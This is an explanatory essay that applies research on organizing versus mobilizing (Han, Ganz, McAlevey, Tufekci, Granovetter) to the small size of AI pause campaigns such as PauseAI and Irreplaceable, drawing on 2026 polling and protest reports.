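# Organizing versus mobilizing in digitally networked movements such as AI pause campaigns

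## The AI pause groups and the question about them

AI pause groups campaign mainly for a pause, freeze or ban on developing more powerful artificial intelligence. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and has chapters in about a dozen countries. By autumn 2026, several other groups were holding protests with similar demands. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, yet most protests for a pause draw dozens or hundreds of people. Research on social movements offers one possible explanation, based on the distinction between organizing people and mobilizing them.

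### What the polls measure

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast.

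Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked a starker question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among adults, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival. That reading is slightly generous, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen and still think it remote. Roser's broader finding is better supported, because more people were negative about AI than positive in each of five surveys with random samples and different wordings. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle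 answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Concern about AI is more common than support for a pause. Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what US AI companies should do. Slowing down drew 47%, while 30% chose the option closest to the pause groups' position, to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, likewise reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The groups also stress the danger from autonomous AI, which is not everyone's main worry. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

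People may also agree with the groups but give the issue little weight. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought this but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and did rank AI that high, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. This share is close to the 6% among all voters, although rounding makes the comparison rough. The survey also predates the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll, so AI may rank higher now.

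The crowds are tiny compared with these figures. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to the Stop the AI Race rally there in September. Hundreds marched for a pause in London in November, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a news report in Albanian.

### Organizing, mobilizing and networked movements

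Organizing means developing members' skills, relationships and motivation so that they can lead and recruit others. Mobilizing means getting people who already support the cause to take a particular action, usually by making it easy.

Suppose a group emails a petition to 10,000 people and 500 of them sign within a day or two. For its next petition, it has to write to the list again. Another group spends the same month training 20 people to run their own meetings, and at the end of the month it has nothing to show a politician. But if each of the 20 then holds a meeting for ten neighbours, 200 people have met without further work by the founders, and a few of those may go on to hold meetings themselves. Or most of the 20 may lose interest, and the month's work is wasted. Training is slow and its results are uncertain, so a group in a hurry may prefer the petition.

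Signing the petition is a transactional action, a one-off act that requires no further involvement. Attending a march can be one too, though the same march can be organizing for the people who put it together. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, an article from October 2026, profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put a degree at the University of Leicester on hold and volunteers with PauseAI. Rehman has handed out leaflets, organized media campaigns, given public presentations and helped set up an emergency protest after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Rehman got practice in running a protest, while someone who only attended may have done nothing since. A head count at the protest can't show whether PauseAI is organizing, because that depends on whether it taught volunteers like Rehman these skills or simply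 attracted people who already had them, and on how many such volunteers there are.

Digitally networked movements recruit and coordinate mainly through online platforms, often without a formal organization. The pause groups fit this description only in part. They do much of their recruiting online. For example, the US group Irreplaceable used a web page to sign people up for a national walkout in October 2026 and promised to tell each person the nearest site. Its home page also collects phone numbers for text messages. But these are organizations with names, job titles and, in PauseAI's case, a board, so findings about movements with no formal leadership may apply to them less well.

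### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht after putting a job on hold out of worry about humanity's survival. The group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, many of its larger protests have been timed around international AI summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, thirteen countries at once before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and another international round for the French summit in February 2025. In June 2025, PauseAI held its biggest protest up to then, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and its first PauseCon, a training event. Maxime Fournes is the chief executive of what is now PauseAI Global, Meindertsma chairs its three-person board, and Irina Tavera is its organizing director.

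PauseAI wants to halt work on the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems until it is possible to prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. Huck instead describes the demand as being that companies stop work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI of roughly human ability, until there are rules that effectively control it. The difference is large in practice because a legislature can pass a regulation within a year or two, while nobody can say how long a proof of safety would take.

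PauseAI US is an independent organization with its own campaigns, but it is easy to confuse with PauseAI Global, which lists the US group's executive director, Holly Elmore, among the heads of its national chapters. Facts about one group's finances or volunteers may not apply to the other.

Irreplaceable was still calling itself a new advocacy organization in August 2026. Its programme had three parts: a say for ordinary Americans in how and where AI gets used, a stake in the resulting economy, and a slowdown, by which it meant preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. By October it had a simpler slogan, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on October 20 and sign a petition, "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, part of the nationwide protest, where the demands included new AI regulation from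 Congress. Irreplaceable named 18 partners for the day, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and Women's March. All three are older than Irreplaceable and have their own supporters. Some people at the walkout may therefore have come through networks that other organizations had built for other causes, so the turnout is weak evidence of Irreplaceable's own strength.

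Stop the AI Race was another of the 18 partners. Stop AI is a separate group despite the similar name. Unlike these groups, ControlAI is a professional campaign that offers the public online tools for taking action.

The British group Pull the Plug is an ally of the pause groups but does not demand a pause. Its *About Us* describes a non-violent grassroots movement that opposes neither technology nor AI. The group wants the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions, and to carry out those decisions. If the government refuses, the group intends to set up its own assembly. Its complaints concern harms that AI is already causing. The list in its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* includes misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to build language models and the environmental impact of data centres. Hundreds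 of people joined that march in London on December 5, 2026, according to Murden's (2026) *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, published in the newspaper Socialist Worker.

| Group | Founded, or active by | Demand | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global and chapters | Founded May 2023 | Pause on frontier AI until it is provably safe and under democratic control | Protests, national chapters, training events |
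| PauseAI US | Active by early 2026 | Pause on frontier AI | Its own campaigns in the US |
| Stop the AI Race | Active by September 2026 | Freeze on AI, as a partner in the October walkout | Rallies |
| Irreplaceable | Active by August 2026 | "Freeze AI Now" | National walkout, petition |
| Pull the Plug (ally) | Active by December 2026 | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, university campaign |

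### What needs explaining

Do these groups lack trained leaders, a way of making decisions together, and the ability to outlast a burst of public attention, and if so, is that why they are small? They could lack all three and be small for another reason. A group might have no trained leaders but be small because hardly anyone wants what it wants, in which case training leaders would do little for its size. A group could also draw large crowds for a season without any of the three.

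Small size alone proves nothing, because it has several other possible causes. The groups are young. PauseAI was about three and a half years old in December 2026, and Irreplaceable was already describing itself as a movement before it had planned its first walkout. They may be poor, and a group that cannot pay staff has fewer people to answer volunteers, book halls and keep chapters going. Their demand may be unpopular, or popular with people who would never march for it. Nearly every cause has far more sympathizers than marchers, so a gap between support in polls and turnout at protests would need explaining only if it were wider than that of other movements at the same age.

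Unpopularity is the easiest of these to check against the evidence above. The 30% of US adults who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll are a minority, but they amount to tens of millions of people. Lack of agreement therefore cannot explain a rally of two dozen, though too few of those who agree may care enough to attend. London allows a rough comparison, because PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched there about two weeks apart and each drew hundreds. PauseAI UK called for a pause, while Pull the Plug made the milder demand of citizens' assemblies. If the demand for a pause kept people at home, one would expect Pull the Plug's march to have been clearly larger. This evidence is thin, since "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900 and the two groups recruit from different circles.

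Age and money are harder to separate from organizing, because a new group has had little time to train anyone and trainers cost money. If PauseAI turned out to have few local leaders in 2026, an organizer would call that the reason it is small, while a sympathetic funder might call it normal for a three-year-old group with a small budget. Comparing groups of similar age and income that put different amounts of work into training would help to decide between these explanations. Low motivation is another possible explanation that is hard to separate from a lack of organizing, because organizing is meant partly to develop motivation. An organizer could say that the voters who expect extinction but rank AI below other issues are exactly the people whom nobody has yet organized.

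Researchers and activists disagree about how much the distinction between organizing and mobilizing matters. One view, supported by the political scientist Hahrie Han's research, is that lasting power comes from developing members into leaders. Another, which draws heavily on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's work, is that easy online coordination lets movements grow large before they can make decisions together or change tactics. A third is that a movement can mobilize fast and win without deep organization.

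## The view that lasting power comes from developing members into leaders

Hahrie Han, the political scientist whose research supports this view, began by asking whether some ways of involving people lead them to stay longer, as she explained in the Scholars Strategy Network podcast *Organizing for Leadership*. Leaders of advocacy organizations were telling her that digital tools let them involve more people than ever. But in Egypt, where online coordination helped bring hundreds of thousands of people to Tahrir Square, the military was back in power a few years later. Occupy protesters camped in public places across the United States for months and, in Han's judgement, changed no policy on inequality.

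She answers that people stay when an organization changes what they want and are able to do. A movement that has done this with many of its members can call on them again after a defeat.

### Han's comparison of chapters

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han compared local chapters of two national associations in the US. She had promised them confidentiality, so she calls them People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors. The first group campaigns on environmental issues, and the second recruits doctors and medical students to push for health reform. Han studied three pairs of chapters in each association over two years. She told Good Authority, a political science website, that the chapters in each pair worked on the same issue and had similar surroundings and recruits, but one was better at getting people involved.

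She found three ways of working. Lone wolves rely on information. They master an issue and then write legal briefs, comments on proposed rules or research reports, mostly by themselves. Mobilizers and organizers both rely on people, but only organizers spend time developing them. These types are simplified, and Martin points out in *Building activism* that few organizations stick to one.

The most active chapters both organized and mobilized. Han said in the podcast that chapters that only mobilized had many people but little depth, while chapters that only organized had depth but few people. An online petition can give an organizer hundreds of names, including a few people who might run something themselves. Once trained, those few can fill a hall more reliably than another email would. So a group that gave up petitions and rallies in order to organize would be misreading Han.

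Groups can use the internet for organizing as well as mobilizing. Han described two environmental groups that wanted supporters to write to their local newspapers. One set up an online template, so supporters only had to enter their name, pick a newspaper from a list and click. The other emailed supporters to ask who would like to write a letter, then paired each volunteer with someone nearby to write it together. The first group probably got more letters, but volunteers in the second got to know each other. The sociologist Edward Walker also concludes that, on Han's account, people can do real organizing online. He makes this point in Stepick, Rule and colleagues' *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015), a symposium that shares its title with Han's book.

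### How a volunteer becomes a leader

The process starts with recruitment. A mobilizer writes to a long list and works with whoever replies, so people choose a level of activity they are already comfortable with. An organizer approaches particular people, and often gets other volunteers to do the asking. Two of the active chapters in Han's study held regular evenings when activists met to phone other activists. At one that Han attended, the activists chatted over snacks for the first 15 to 30 minutes, and many of the calls were chatty too.

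Personal ties can even bring in people who do not yet agree with the cause. In the Scholars Strategy Network podcast, Han cites the sociologist Ziad Munson's research on front-line activists in the American anti-abortion movement. About 47% of them had supported abortion rights or had no view on abortion when they first joined. Some had just moved to a new town and wanted friends, and their opinions changed later. Munson's figure covers only people who became activists, so it does not show how many newcomers stayed unconvinced and left. Still, it suggests that groups miss potential activists if they recruit only people who already share their view.

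Mobilizers split work into small tasks that a busy person can finish alone, because every extra demand loses some volunteers. Organizers accept that loss and choose work that people have to do together. In a passage quoted by Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Han argues that someone working alone has only the task to keep them interested, while someone working with others also has a commitment to those people. All three active chapters of People for the Environment held events that mixed politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides, while none of the three less active chapters did.

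Working together makes people leaders only if they also have something to decide. In one less active chapter, a volunteer described a staff member who told activists what to do "so that it's easy for them". Leaders of the active chapters set a goal and let volunteers work out how to reach it. They asked people to plan events as well as attend them. Dale, a doctor in Han's study, started by making calls at a phone bank. Other leaders then asked Dale to run one and helped make it a success. Han suggests that anyone thinking of joining a group ask whether it would matter that they in particular were missing if they stayed at home.

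Responsibility of this kind can go badly wrong without coaching. Joy Cushman, an organizer who took part in Stepick and colleagues' symposium, says organizers give people more responsibility than they can handle at first, then train and support them so they can grow into it. Mobilizers also coach volunteers, but mostly on technique, such as how to use a phone script. Organizers also help volunteers deal with nerves and discouragement and think about why they are doing the work.

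After an event, the organizer and the volunteer review it together. Suppose 12 people came to a meeting when the volunteer had hoped for 40. A mobilizer might record the number and book a better-known speaker next time. An organizer would ask how the volunteer had invited people, and might find that nine of the 12 had received a personal call. The volunteer could then use that lesson again and teach it to someone else. Noah Glusenkamp, another contributor to the symposium and an admirer of the book, wanted much more detail on this step and noted how little anyone knows about doing it well.

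In the last step, the volunteer recruits and coaches others. Han illustrates this with Barack Obama's presidential campaigns, which she studied with Elizabeth McKenna. Alex Waters, who had been paralysed in a diving accident, thought it absurd when the campaign asked him to be a field organizer, because he could not knock on doors or dial a phone. The campaign explained that local volunteers would contact the voters, and that his job was to develop those volunteers into leaders. He became one of its most successful organizers, measured by the number of voters his volunteers reached. Han told Good Authority that 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams in 2012, and that these teams brought 2.2 million volunteers into the campaign.

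These numbers are evidence against the complaint that organizing is too slow to reach a large scale. They are weaker evidence about whether it lasts, because an election campaign ends on a fixed day. The Obama campaign also had a famous candidate and a great deal of money. Whether a small group grows depends largely on how many new leaders each leader trains before burning out or moving away. If the average is two, the group grows, but if it is below one, the group shrinks even when the coaching is good.

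### Ganz on strategy and teams

Marshall Ganz worked with Cesar Chavez to build the United Farm Workers union and later taught at Harvard. He defines strategy as "turning what you have into what you need to get what you want". What a group has includes what its members know and whom they know, so Ganz argues that a leadership team with varied backgrounds will make better plans than a single leader or a team of similar people. For example, a group trying to influence a city council may not realize that one of its volunteers used to work for a councillor, and it will miss what the volunteer learned there unless the volunteer helps make the plan.

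Ganz and Han were among the researchers who tested ideas about leadership on the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. For *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), Andrews, Ganz and colleagues interviewed the heads of the club's local groups and chapters by telephone and surveyed 1,624 members of their executive committees. The club had about 750,000 members at the time and some 12,500 leadership posts, roughly one for every 60 members. Most members had joined by mail and never met anyone from their local group. Some groups still involved hundreds of people in their activities, while others involved fewer than ten.

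The researchers asked how many volunteers in each group gave at least five hours a week, and whether its leaders planned together, shared goals and held one another to account. Groups with more of these committed volunteers had more participants, and so did groups whose leaders worked as a team. A favourable local political climate made no detectable difference to participation, and money from the national organization did not raise it. Having more registered members helped mainly because larger groups tended to have more committed volunteers. Leaders in close-knit teams also reported that their own skills had improved more.

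Two of the results fit the theory less well. The researchers combined training, retreats, social events and outreach to new members into one measure of "support activities", which had no clear effect on participation once they controlled for committed volunteers, teamwork and local fund-raising. Training may work by producing committed volunteers, in which case the analysis already counted its effect, or holding more training events may do little by itself. The other result concerns public recognition, meaning how far officials, journalists and others treated the group as a voice worth hearing. The local political climate mattered a great deal for recognition, but teamwork among leaders made no detectable difference. Campaigning and election work were associated with more recognition, so a well-run team may still need to do things that outsiders notice.

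### McAlevey and the structure test

Jane McAlevey, who died in 2024, spent much of her career as a union organizer and negotiator before taking a doctorate, according to Commons Library's *Jane McAlevey Organizing Extraordinaire*. She criticizes mobilizing more harshly than Han does. In *No Shortcuts* (2016), she blames four decades of progressive decline in the US on a shift from deep organizing to shallow mobilizing, made worse by a split between unions and other social movements. She distinguishes three approaches by who does the work of winning.

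In advocacy, professionals such as lawyers, researchers and lobbyists do the work. This can win limited reforms, such as McAlevey's example of forcing car companies to install seatbelts. Mobilizing brings in large numbers of people, but staff make the plans, and those who turn up are often the same committed activists each time, without the support of most of their co-workers or neighbours. In organizing, ordinary people who have never thought of themselves as activists help to analyse who holds power, design the strategy and negotiate the result. McAlevey still supports using rallies and petitions, but as tactics within a plan that these people have helped to make.

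McAlevey also disagrees with Han about whom to train. Han studied what McAlevey calls self-selecting groups, where people come because they already care about the issue. Training them produces better activists, but those activists may have no following. McAlevey would look for "organic leaders", the people whom others in a workplace or congregation already trust. They rarely have a title, seldom think of themselves as leaders and often do not want to talk to the organizer. Winning one over may bring in a whole department, so McAlevey considers it a better use of time than training whoever volunteers.

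Organizers need evidence to identify these people, since the most talkative supporter may have little influence. McAlevey uses the structure test, a small collective action that shows how many people in each part of a workplace will act and how much risk they will take. Locker's *Book Review* mentions a day when everyone wears a union sticker and organizers count how many people the leaders in each department persuaded. Rutgers' *How Jane McAlevey Transformed Labor Movement* describes a sequence from attending a meeting to wearing buttons at work to joining walkouts. The Nation (2024) attributes to the United Auto Workers a version in which workers sign a petition that their employer will see, and organizers aim for 70%.

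Suppose a union is considering a strike at a hospital with 200 workers in four departments. It first asks everyone to sign a petition for more staff. A few weeks later, it asks them to pose for a group photograph for a poster, which is riskier because managers can see their faces. Finally, it holds a strike vote. These invented figures show how many people in each department take part in the first two tests and how many vote to strike.

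| Department | Workers | Petition | Photograph | Vote to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day nurses | 70 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| Night nurses | 40 | 34 | 33 | 22 |
| Technicians | 50 | 44 | 20 | 46 |
| Kitchen and cleaning | 40 | 12 | 33 | 37 |
| **Total** | **200** | **154 (77%)** | **148 (74%)** | **172 (86%)** |

The petition looks like a success overall, but when the organizers break it down by department, they find that only 12 of the 40 kitchen and cleaning workers have signed, so the union probably has no leader there. The organizers ask those workers which coworker they go to with a problem at work, and several name a cook who has ignored the union so far. After some long conversations the cook agrees to help, and 33 people from the department appear in the photograph.

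The photograph shows that support among the technicians is weak. Fewer than half of the 44 who signed the petition will show their faces in it. Whoever collected the signatures was popular enough to get people to sign but could not persuade them to take a risk. The organizers look for the person the technicians really follow, and by the time of the vote the department is united.

In the vote, only 22 of the 40 nurses on the night shift support a strike. Total support is 86%, but McAlevey would tell the union to wait. She argues in *The Strike As the Ultimate Structure Test* (2018) that strikes in the US need at least 90% of workers to take part, and that organizers preparing for one should spend their time on the workers who do not yet support it. With 18 night nurses likely to keep working, managers might keep the wards open at night. A union that looked only at the totals would have found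 three good results and missed this problem, which might lose it the strike. The 90% figure is an organizer's rule of thumb, and it might be too strict for workers whom an employer cannot easily replace.

Some socialists object that in this model paid union staff pick the leaders, when workers ought to elect their own. The objection has some force, because McAlevey promises that ordinary people will make the strategy themselves, and a method for finding influential people does not make those people answerable to anyone.

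McAlevey's historical claim is harder to assess than her method. The labour and civil rights movements organized deeply, through workplaces and Black churches, and won a great deal. But she describes how opponents later undid much of it through trade rules, court appointments and decades of campaigning. Deep organization did not prevent this, or did not last long enough to do so. She credits the gains that lasted to laws with real enforcement and to a change in what most people took for granted. Strong organizations may have been necessary to win those laws, but the laws also protected people who had never belonged to one.

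### How committed members help leaders to bargain

Han's 2014 study measured how many people took part, which is not the same as measuring power. She, McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa studied the connection between participation and power at six organizations in *Prisms of the People* (2021). One was a coalition that kept up a protest in Phoenix for 104 days in 2010, and another helped restore voting rights to people in Virginia who had been in prison. Han, McKenna and Oyakawa argue that members who are committed to one another and to the organization give its leaders more room to negotiate.

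Suppose a group campaigns for a pause on frontier AI, and a legislature offers a law requiring safety tests instead. If the group's supporters signed up only for a pause, its leaders may lose them by accepting. If the leaders refuse, the supporters may have drifted away by the time the legislature returns to the subject. A group whose members helped make its strategy can discuss the offer with them, then either accept the law as a first step or reject it and still have people to call on next year. Legislators who know this have a reason to make a better offer.

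All six organizations had achieved something notable, so the book is better evidence of how committed members can help than of how often they do. Other groups with equally devoted members may have won nothing because their opponents were too strong or their demand was too large.

### Did organizing make the chapters active?

The active chapters in Han's 2014 study may have attracted better volunteers, though her pairing of chapters makes this less likely. David Karpf, a scholar of political communication and former Sierra Club board member, notes in Stepick and colleagues' symposium that chapters of one association share a name and a mission, so neither can explain why some flourish and others barely survive. Because Han also matched chapters by the kind of community and the kind of people, she can largely rule out friendlier towns or more educated members as explanations.

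Han could match chapters only on traits that someone had measured. One chapter might have had an unusually gifted founder, or a group of old friends who joined together. With only six pairs, one or two such accidents could change the findings. Han also picked chapters because they differed in activity and then looked for differences in how they worked. Anyone who compares enough habits this way will find some that differ by chance.

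Cause and effect may also run the other way. The less active chapters held few social events partly because too few people would have come. According to Cushman's summary of the book, some leaders turned to organizing when they had more work than they could do alone, but others did so when a wave of public interest suddenly brought them more volunteers and money, so in those cases the volunteers came before the organizing. Walker likewise suspects that circumstances matter more, and leaders' choices less, than Han implies. In a passage that Vanessa Rule quotes in the symposium, Han replies that outside pressure alone did not guarantee that a chapter would organize, and that the experience and willingness of its core leaders mattered too.

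The Sierra Club study covers far more groups but has a similar weakness, because it measures them at only one point in time. Groups with many participants have more people who might become committed volunteers, so the numbers of participants and volunteers could be correlated even if the volunteers attracted nobody. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people mostly get involved through activities such as hikes, which someone committed has to arrange first. That is plausible, but showing it would take data over several years.

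A more convincing test would coach some chapters chosen at random and follow both the coached and uncoached chapters for a few years. Han's later field experiments instead tested how an organization's approach affects steps such as signing a petition or attending a meeting. The way a chapter treats its volunteers probably matters, since chapters of the same organization in similar surroundings ended up so different. But the existing evidence doesn't show how much a weak chapter would gain by copying a strong one.

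### Groups with no workplace or congregation

The evidence from environmental groups applies to pause groups better than the evidence from unions does. People for the Environment had no workplace to organize, and neither did the Sierra Club, most of whose members had only paid their dues. Both drew people who cared about an issue, as PauseAI does. But Han studied mostly white, middle-class and upper-class Americans, and she asks whether what she found holds for people with fewer resources or in other countries. Martin is unsure whether her findings apply beyond American environmental and medical campaigns.

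Small chapters also have few potential leaders to choose from. The median Sierra Club group had 1,091 members, but only four volunteers who gave five hours a week. At that rate, a new pause chapter with 100 supporters would not have even one. The chapter's rate would probably be higher, since someone who seeks out a small group with an unusual demand is likely to be keener than someone who answered a mailing from a famous one. Still, a chapter that begins with a few dozen people may need to mobilize to find more potential leaders.

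Developing leaders also takes money that donors may be reluctant to give. Karpf once chaired a Sierra Club committee that paid for organizers at 20 sites. The programme met its goals and the local chapters loved it, but it closed after a few years because the handful of large donors it depended on were less enthusiastic. Karpf observes that organizing is expensive and that advertising campaigns are easier to fund. A pause group that mobilizes more than it organizes may understand the difference but be unable to afford more organizing.

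McAlevey's methods are harder to transfer. A structure test needs a fixed list of people, so that the organizer can see who is missing. If 154 people sign a pause group's online petition, the group has no such list and can't calculate what percentage signed. Strangers who find a group online also lack an organic leader whom they already trust. A chapter could still test its volunteers by asking each to bring two people to the next meeting and noting who does. That would show who has some influence, but not how much of the public the group has failed to reach.

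Pause groups could get round this by working inside institutions that others have built, such as universities, churches, professional bodies and unions. National Nurses United was a partner in the October walkout. If the union counted who left each ward of a hospital, such a walkout could be a real structure test, and the people who brought their wards out would be worth training. But the group would have to begin with what those nurses care about, which may be AI in their own hospital rather than human extinction.

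Even then, a pause group would have a different kind of power from striking nurses, who withhold work that their hospital cannot do without. Few supporters of a pause, other than AI company employees, have anything that the companies need and could not get elsewhere. However well a pause group trains its members, most of them will have to pressure the companies indirectly, through legislators, voters and the press.

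## The view that cheap online coordination leaves movements short of capacity

Groups that have to work through legislators, voters and the press often try to impress them with a crowd, and the internet has made crowds much easier to gather. Tufekci (2017), in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, argues that movements lose something as a result. Han studied what working together does for individual volunteers, but Tufekci is more concerned with what it does for the group, especially whether thousands of people who came together last week can agree on what to do next week. She interviewed hundreds of protesters in Istanbul in 2013, analysed a survey of more than a thousand people who had protested in Cairo in 2011, and has taken part in such movements since the 1990s.

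### How a crowd grows

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how two almost identical crowds can behave in opposite ways. He assumed that each person joins a riot only after seeing a certain number of others join, and called that number the person's threshold. At that point, the person starts to see the benefits of joining as greater than the costs. The costs fall as the riot grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

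In an example from Granovetter, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

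If r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined. The second crowd stops at 1%. A tiny protest is therefore weak evidence that few people care, since many may be waiting for one another.

Granovetter wrote long before social media, but his model suggests two ways in which online tools help a protest grow. First, they make it easier to take part, for instance by letting people find the time and place in a minute, and this lowers people's thresholds. If every threshold in the stalled crowd fell by one, the two people who had been waiting for two others would need only one, and all 100 would join. Second, online tools let people see how many others are taking part. Someone with a threshold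 of 50 who can see only ten neighbours will stay at home even if thousands have joined across town. Seeing those thousands on a phone has much the same effect as lowering that person's threshold.

Tufekci describes something like this in Egypt, where many people disliked the government but did not know how many others did, a situation social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. On January 25, 2010, about 150 people protested against the police in Cairo's Tahrir Square. A year later, a Facebook page invited its followers to the same annual protest. Hundreds of thousands publicly clicked that they would attend, and a few thousand came on the first day. One veteran activist told Tufekci that the people in the square were no longer just your friends but "your Facebook friends." President Hosni Mubarak resigned within 18 days. Facebook was not the only change, since a revolution in Tunisia had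 just shown Egyptians that a dictator could fall.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than those in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds in which people sometimes join a little earlier than the model predicts or hold back when it predicts they will join. A small amount of this randomness made the result depend much less on one missing person. It could also start a riot in a crowd with too few people willing to go first, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. Both papers are theoretical, so they show one way a crowd could grow quickly but not how often this happens.

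### What slow preparation builds

The 100 people in Granovetter's square do not need to know one another or agree on anything beyond joining. Tufekci thinks this gets networked movements into trouble. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. With the Sherpas' help, many people climb higher than their own skills would take them, but if a storm comes or an oxygen tank fails, they need the skills they never had to learn.

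Before the internet, activists learned to work together by doing tedious work. Tufekci uses the term "network internalities" for the trust, the habit of deciding together and the ability to delegate that people gain when they solve problems as a group over time. The task can be unimportant, as long as it is hard enough that they have to cooperate.

The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956 shows how the work of coordination can build a movement's capacity. Black residents refused to ride segregated buses for a year, and many still had to get to work, so organizers ran a carpool of about 325 private cars with dozens of dispatch and pickup points. This took a great many meetings. A shared spreadsheet could do much of that job today. But the boycotters spent months settling problems together, and they kept going when someone bombed Martin Luther King Jr.'s house and when the city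 temporarily banned the carpools.

During clashes in Cairo in November 2011, four people in their early twenties set up a network that used Twitter and online spreadsheets to coordinate almost all the supplies for ten field hospitals. Only two of the four were in the city. The network's founder, a pharmacy student, went from the idea to the first steps in five minutes. The network very likely saved lives, but because four people did work that might once have taken a large committee, far fewer people got practice in running something together.

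A movement that coordinates online can still give its members difficult problems to solve together, as the environmental group in Han's research did when it paired volunteers to write letters. But organizers with a rally in three days have little reason to choose this slower method, and they may not notice that their members lack the practice until the rally is over.

### Three capacities

Tufekci judges movements by their capacities and concentrates on three. Narrative capacity is the ability to draw attention to an issue and get the public to take the movement's account of it seriously. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt business as usual, keep doing so, and withstand consequences such as arrests or a public backlash. Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to credibly threaten politicians' careers or to change how institutions make decisions.

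A movement can be strong in one capacity and weak in the others. Online tools help most with narrative capacity, because activists no longer depend on newspapers and television to report their actions. They help much less with electoral and institutional capacity, because elections and legislation take years of work, and a movement that wants to influence them needs a way to choose a strategy and stick to it. Tufekci's argument depends throughout on this ability to decide together, though she does not count it as a fourth capacity.

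### The 1963 march, Gezi Park and Occupy

The March on Washington in August 1963 took six months to prepare, and hundreds of people worked on it directly during the last two. Bayard Rustin, who ran the logistics, insisted on a $16,000 sound system because he wanted the whole crowd to hear instructions. Most marches rented one for $1,000 or $2,000. The organizers kept mayonnaise out of the sandwiches to stop them spoiling in the heat. Someone sabotaged the sound system the night before the march, and one of the organizers persuaded the attorney general to have army technicians rebuild it by morning.

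They also had to settle political disputes. John Lewis, the young chairman of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, planned to call the government's civil rights bill "too little and too late". Other leaders objected, and Lewis changed the speech after King and A. Philip Randolph appealed to him personally. These leaders had worked together for years and could expect to do so again.

Tufekci believes that those in power saw the 1963 March on Washington as a sign that the organization behind it could do much more. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year. The march was one of several causes, so the law's passage cannot show how much legislators were responding to that organization.

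Fifty years later, protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop the government from demolishing it. Within days, the protests had spread across Turkey, and volunteers in the park were running a clinic, a library and a kitchen that served three hot meals a day. A polling firm found that 93% of participants said they had come as ordinary citizens rather than as members of an organization. More than 120 non-governmental organizations belonged to a platform that nominally supported the protest, but Tufekci attended one of its meetings and counted about 13 people.

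This worked well until the government offered to negotiate and nobody could say who should speak for the protesters. The government first invited a group that included television actors with no connection to the protest, and the protesters derided the choice. It then invited some activists and leaders of non-governmental organizations. Tufekci argues that the government was able to choose the movement's representatives because the movement had not chosen any itself.

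The second delegation came back with an offer to put the park's future to a public vote. Word reached the park at about three in the morning. Some people wanted to declare victory and leave a single tent as a symbol, while others suspected a trick. The next day, they broke into groups of several hundred and talked for about nine hours, but they had no agreed way to reach a decision. Individuals began to decide for themselves, and some took down tents while others stayed. The prime minister then announced that the protesters should leave, and within hours the police cleared the park by force.

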